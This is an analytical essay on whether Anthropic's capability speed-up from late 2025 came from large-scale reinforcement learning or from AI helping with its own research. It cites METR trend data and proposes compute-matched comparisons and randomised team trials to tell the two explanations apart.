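The blogger nostalgebraist attributes Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 to its adoption of large-scale RL, which OpenAI had adopted in 2024. The dates fit this explanation better than they fit AI assistance. OpenAI sped up when it introduced reasoning models, before any model could do much research by itself. If AI assistance had caused Anthropic's speed-up, OpenAI should have sped up again at about the same time, because its staff also had strong coding agents. METR's broader figures show little sign of a second jump that large. With models from every developer included, METR finds a speed-up of 1.4 instead of 1.9. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

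Anthropic's internal models are the main evidence for continued acceleration. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after, but adding the unreleased models makes the trend steeper. However, the comparison exaggerates the change if it dates older models by their public release.

Mythos may also have been an unusually large increase in training compute. Todd notes it cost customers about five times as much as the previous model, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company can't keep increasing the size of its models that quickly, so progress would slow afterwards even if AI were helping researchers.

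Large-scale RL could have started Anthropic's speed-up in 2025 and also produced the AI agents whose assistance has kept it going since. METR's view that non-AI factors mattered more at the beginning is consistent with this.

### How to tell the explanations apart

If RL caused the speed-up, progress should slow when RL can no longer take a larger share of the compute. *METR time horizons* predicted early in 2026 that this would happen in 2026 or 2027. Time horizons were then growing about tenfold a year. METR's November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially and gives no clear sign of a slowdown. This is only weak evidence against the RL explanation, because METR changed its tasks and a trend fitted over a long period can hide a recent change.

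A better test would use each model's RL and pretraining compute and the date its training ended. If RL caused the speed-up, capability should rise with RL compute, and two models trained a year apart with the same amounts of each should differ about as much as they would have before the speed-up. If AI researchers are finding better methods faster, the newer model should be much better for the same compute. Developers could check this using little compute by training small models with last year's methods and this year's. They would also have to report how much compute they used for experiments, since more experiments can speed up discovery without help from AI.

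Records of how long each stage takes would help show whether training runs are becoming the limit. If AI is already doing much of the work, the labour in preparation and post-training should take fewer weeks, and pretraining should fill a growing share of each cycle until the company shortens its runs. An experiment could measure AI's effect more directly by randomly giving some research teams the newest model and others an older one, though METR warns that such trials are very difficult to run.

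Some of the necessary data already exists. Anthropic gave METR figures for its pretraining and RL compute, benchmark scores for internal models, and its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. Outsiders could test nostalgebraist's explanation with even a rough published index of RL compute over time, without the absolute amounts.
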